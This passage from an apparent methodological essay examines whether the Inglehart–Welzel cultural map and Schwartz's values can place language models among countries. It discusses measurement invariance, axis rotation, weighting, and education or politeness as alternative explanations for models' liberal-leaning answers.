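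An index can be useful even if its parts are unrelated. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, where adding up units of different drinks gives a sensible total whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Welzel applies similar reasoning to values in a reply to the sociologist Maksim Rudnev, which Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. Two countries can reach the same score through different mixtures of answers, and Welzel argues that these mixtures can substitute for each other if the same outcomes follow. He calls this "compositional substitutability".

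Welzel and other colleagues later offered an explanation of why the tests fail. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country whose average is close to 1 can't have much variation. The largest possible standard deviation for an average of m is

√((m − 1)(10 − m))

On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible standard deviation is 4.5 when the average is 5.5, but only 0.94 when the average is 1.1. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, random error can make up much of the remaining variation and make the questions seem unrelated. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) therefore describes failed tests of measurement equivalence as an arithmetical artefact of large differences between countries' averages. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* (Zhirkov and Welzel, 2024) examined attitudes to sexual freedom and found that differences between countries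 in how well the questions fitted together reflected little more than differences in the spread of answers.

### The critics' reply

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer that statistical methods for ordered categories can handle answers bunched at the end of a scale. They also consider the appeal to outside correlations circular, because it assumes that the scores are comparable. If people in rich countries were more used to surveys and gave bolder answers in favour of free choice, this bias alone would make the index correlate with wealth, and the correlation would seem to confirm the index.

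Averaging cancels errors that differ randomly from person to person, but not errors that everyone in a country shares, such as those from a bad translation. In Sokolov's example, people in two countries like something equally and should average 3.5 on a four-point scale. If respondents in one country prefer extreme answers and those in the other avoid them, the averages move toward 4 and 3, creating a false gap of up to a third of the scale. Sokolov notes, however, that real differences in response style are often small.

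Shared errors can also inflate the correlations between country averages that Welzel and Inglehart rely on. Sokolov simulated 100,000 people in 100 countries, with a correlation of 0.25 between two attitudes. When he added related biases to the country averages for the two attitudes, the correlation between those averages rose to 0.55. But he assigned people to countries at random, so the true averages hardly differed and even small biases had a large effect. Real countries differ much more, so the inflation in WVS data is probably smaller.

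His more informative evidence is that the choice questions alone correlate at 0.81 with a measure of effective democracy, nearly as high as the whole index at 0.83. The autonomy and voice questions correlate at only 0.57 and 0.58. Much of the outside evidence for the index may therefore depend on a few questions about sexual and reproductive freedom.

In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), Rudnev objects that a middling score is ambiguous. A score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean tolerance of homosexuality without much support for children's independence, the reverse, or moderate support for both. He doubts that strength in one of these attitudes can make up for a lack of the other. He also mentions an earlier dispute over whether the self-expression index is consistent in East Asia. That dispute matters for any claim that Chinese models have values unlike those of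 Chinese people.

### How much the bias matters

Bratt tried to measure how much ignoring failed invariance tests affects results in practice. Using European Social Survey data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, he compared simple country averages for trust with scores corrected for unequal loadings and intercepts. The two correlated at about 0.98 or higher in every round. The simple averages overstated the certainty of differences between countries but barely changed the ranking.

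This result may not extend to the map, because European countries are more alike than the countries in the WVS. Sokolov made a similar comparison for the choice questions worldwide. The raw and corrected averages correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 in three waves of the survey and at 0.82 in another. These correlations are still high, but they cover only the most comparable questions in the index. He could not calculate corrected scores for the other groups of questions, which failed even the first level.

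Bratt concludes that passing the test for measurement invariance does not guarantee equivalence either. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European survey switched from interviewers to questionnaires that people filled in themselves. People may admit to less trust when no interviewer is present, so Bratt used the switch to check whether the test would detect a known difference in method. The test could miss that difference if the switch lowered all the trust answers together.

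The two sides still disagree about whether self-expression is one underlying value or just a useful total, and they have no agreed estimate of the bias in countries' positions on the map. That bias would have to be very large to account for the distance between Jordan and Sweden, but a much smaller bias could account for smaller gaps, such as those between a model's nearest and third-nearest countries.

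### Coordinates without a country

The defence of the Inglehart–Welzel map relies on outside evidence about countries, such as the fit between Sweden's position and its laws, elections and economy. A language model has no laws, elections or economy, so nothing comparable can confirm its self-expression score. Facts about the developer's country are a poor substitute, because Chinese models fall on the same side of the map as American ones.

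*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021) gives an example of such confirmation. It examines a WVS scale of beliefs such as that military rule can be an essential feature of democracy. The scale failed the first level of equivalence, but people in countries that scored high on it also tended to overrate how democratic their own country was, as the theory predicts. This is a reasonable defence of the scale for countries, but it doesn't carry over to language models, which have no country of their own to rate.

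A model doesn't gain Sweden's supporting evidence by having Sweden's coordinates. In this invented example, the answers are in standard deviations from the world average, and each counts equally:

| Question | Country | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Signing petitions | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Post-materialist aims | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Most people can be trusted | 0.6 | −0.8 |
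| Happiness | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Self-expression (average) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If Welzel is right about substitutability, a country whose people gave the model's answers should have much the same institutions as the country the model is compared with. His evidence is outcomes across about 100 countries, and there is no similar evidence for models.

A model's behaviour toward users could replace that record. Suppose researchers ranked many models by self-expression score, then asked each for advice about divorce or help organising a petition. If higher-scoring models gave more permissive advice and helped more readily, the scores would describe something real about them, even if it had nothing to do with Sweden. The evidence so far is mixed. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned toward self-expression on everyday requests too, but Song and colleagues found only weak agreement between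 questionnaires and replies on Schwartz's values.

The usual equivalence tests are little help here because they require respondents who hold a value to different degrees, and repeated runs of one model differ only by chance. Researchers could treat many different models as the respondents, but they would need far more models than most studies include, and many of them would be closely related.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version doesn't fully avoid the difficulty. If the loading stays the same,

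change in answer = change in intercept + loading × change in value

Suppose tuning raises a model's rating of homosexuality from 6 to 8.5. If tuning also made the model reluctant to condemn anything in a survey, and this reluctance alone adds 1.5 points, only 1 point can reflect a change in the value itself. One question can't separate these two effects. It would help to add questions where reluctance to condemn moves the score in the opposite direction, and to look at the model's ordinary replies.

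### Rotation, weights and borders

Even if every question worked identically everywhere, the positions would still depend on how researchers draw the map. Principal component analysis finds the plane that captures the most variation, but the axes can point in any direction within it. Inglehart and Welzel's axes are easy to name, but others would fit the data equally well. Turning them by 45 degrees gives

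new first axis = (x + y)/√2

new second axis = (y − x)/√2

where x is self-expression and y is secular-rational values. The table applies this to Inglehart and Welzel's predicted positions for 2005:

| Country | Self-expression | Secular-rational | New first axis | New second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.38 | 1.69 | 2.88 | −0.49 |
| United States | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.96 | −1.60 |
| Uruguay | 0.67 | −0.31 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
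| Egypt | −0.59 | −1.57 | −1.53 | −0.69 |

With the new axes, the distances between countries stay the same, so a model's nearest country does too, but the descriptions change. On the original horizontal axis, the United States is much closer to Sweden than to Uruguay. On the new first axis, which runs from traditional and survival values to secular and self-expression values, it is closer to Uruguay. Nguyen and Ahmad's ten models all leaned toward self-expression but differed on secular values. They would probably differ on both of the new axes, although their answers would not have changed.

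A model's position on the map also depends on how the answers are weighted. Tao and colleagues took their weights from a principal component analysis of individual answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* instead weights every component of an axis equally and counts four of the child-rearing qualities separately. These qualities make up half of the eight components of the secular-rational axis, whereas the usual method has one autonomy index among five questions. This could make a considerable difference for models, because their child-rearing answers are so unlike most people's.

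Nine of the 40 countries in that study also lacked enough data on at least one component, so their positions come from fewer questions. The gaps were mostly in politically and morally sensitive questions, and in authoritarian, religious or post-conflict societies. The positions farthest from the models may therefore be among the least precise.

Inglehart and Welzel drew the borders around groups such as "Protestant Europe" by hand, enclosing countries that share a religious, linguistic or colonial history. The statistical analysis produces only points. Welzel's later scheme has ten zones, four of which are parts of the West, and it divides Muslim countries between two zones. Saying that a model falls inside a zone therefore adds a historical label to its coordinates. In the table above, the United States was closer to Uruguay than to Sweden, though people usually call the United States and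 Sweden Western, but not Uruguay.

### Wealth, education or good manners

According to the theory behind the map, economic development changes values. As societies move from farming to industry and then to knowledge-based work, people become more secular and then put more weight on self-expression. Prosperous, educated societies should therefore fall in the upper right of the map, whatever their nationality. Welzel and Inglehart defend their scales by citing close links with development, but those links are also a reason not to read the map as a chart of national character.

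A national average can hide the group that a model resembles most. Suppose a fifth of the people in one country are graduates, who average 1.6 on self-expression, and everyone else averages 0.2. The national average is then 0.48. In a richer country, half the people are graduates, who average 2.0, and the rest average 1.2, so the national average is 1.6. A model that scores 1.6 seems to belong to the richer country, but it matches the poorer country's graduates equally well.

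Surveys of finished models give some support to this reading. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models' answers matched those of Japanese people almost as well as those of Dutch people, and Japan is rich and highly educated but isn't Western. The raters for InstructGPT also fit this reading, since over half identified as South-East Asian and most had a degree. Still, the first result compares models with whole countries, and the second describes only one group of raters. Neither tests the models against educated people in poorer countries.

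A third possibility is that models have learned a norm of tolerance and politeness rather than the outlook of any population. An assistant trained to avoid insulting its users is less likely to call homosexuality or abortion unjustifiable, and this alone would move it up and to the right on the map. Claude's rating of 10 out of 10 for homosexuality, above every national average, could come from this norm. But politeness doesn't easily explain the child-rearing answers, because few people would be offended if a model said that children should learn obedience.

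Different tests could separate the three explanations:

| Test | Western nation | Educated or affluent people | Norm of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with groups split by country, education and income | Matches Westerners at most levels of education | Matches graduates or affluent people in many countries | Matches no group consistently |
| Ask about subjects unlikely to offend, such as prices or petitions | Western answers | Answers typical of graduates | No consistent lean |
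| Ask about groups that liberals tend to dislike | As selective as a Western public | As selective as graduates | Equally tolerant of all groups |
| Tune a base model on pairs that differ only in courtesy | Little change expected | Little change expected | Moves toward tolerant answers |

The first test needs no new survey, because the WVS already records respondents' education and income. Researchers would need to compare models with individuals or social groups instead of national averages. They should also analyze education and income separately, since a poorly paid teacher and a rich trader may have different values. The last test is the most relevant to preference fine-tuning, because if courtesy alone moved a model across the map, raters could cause the shift without preferring any answer for its values.

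Answers to a single question can also contradict a general label. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) tested PaLM, a 2022 Google model, on whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbours. Its answers were closest to those of Russians and Vietnamese people and furthest from those of the Dutch. This is one question and an old model, and PaLM's answers to another WVS question changed with the wording. But the result doesn't fit the idea that every language model starts with the views of a liberal Western country.

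### Values that most countries share

Countries don't differ much in Schwartz's values, which limits their use as a guide to nationality. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large datasets, each with its own way of measuring values, and found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. The datasets covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 WVS respondents in 62 countries.

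Because values vary much more within countries than between them, *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* redefines culture as a system of norms rather than the values a country's people share. This system lies behind the country's institutions and exists outside individuals. On this view, a questionnaire about personal values doesn't measure culture directly even in people. A model's answers are further removed from culture, because a model has no courts, schools or markets of its own.

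The similarity between countries may be fairly recent. Greenfield (2013) argues that urbanisation, communications technology and formal schooling have made countries more alike and the people within them more varied. She doubts that Fischer and Schwartz would have found the same pattern decades earlier. If she is right, a model trained largely on the writing of educated city-dwellers could share the values of such people in many countries.

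Schwartz's framework has some advantages over the other two. Hofstede's dimensions apply only to countries, but *Are Individual-Level and Country-Level Value Structures Different?* found that Schwartz's values have a similar, though not identical, structure among individuals and among countries. His 21-item questionnaire had problems with equivalence across Europe, but later research found his revised version approximately equivalent there. Song and colleagues, however, gave their models the older 21- and 40-item versions. The theory may also work less well outside rich countries. Strack and Dobewall used data from 33 countries in the European Social Survey to examine an earlier conclusion that Schwartz's circle of values fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies".

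In Song and colleagues' comparison, tuning raised the questionnaire score for benevolence by more than a point in three of four models. This is very little evidence of a shift toward any particular country's values. Suppose country averages for benevolence run from 4.5 to 5.0 on a six-point scale, and tuning moves a model from 3.7 to 4.7. The model is now closer to the average in every country, including India, Egypt and Sweden. To link the change to one region, researchers would need to show that the model's whole pattern of priorities had moved closer to that region's than to others', especially on the values where countries differ most.
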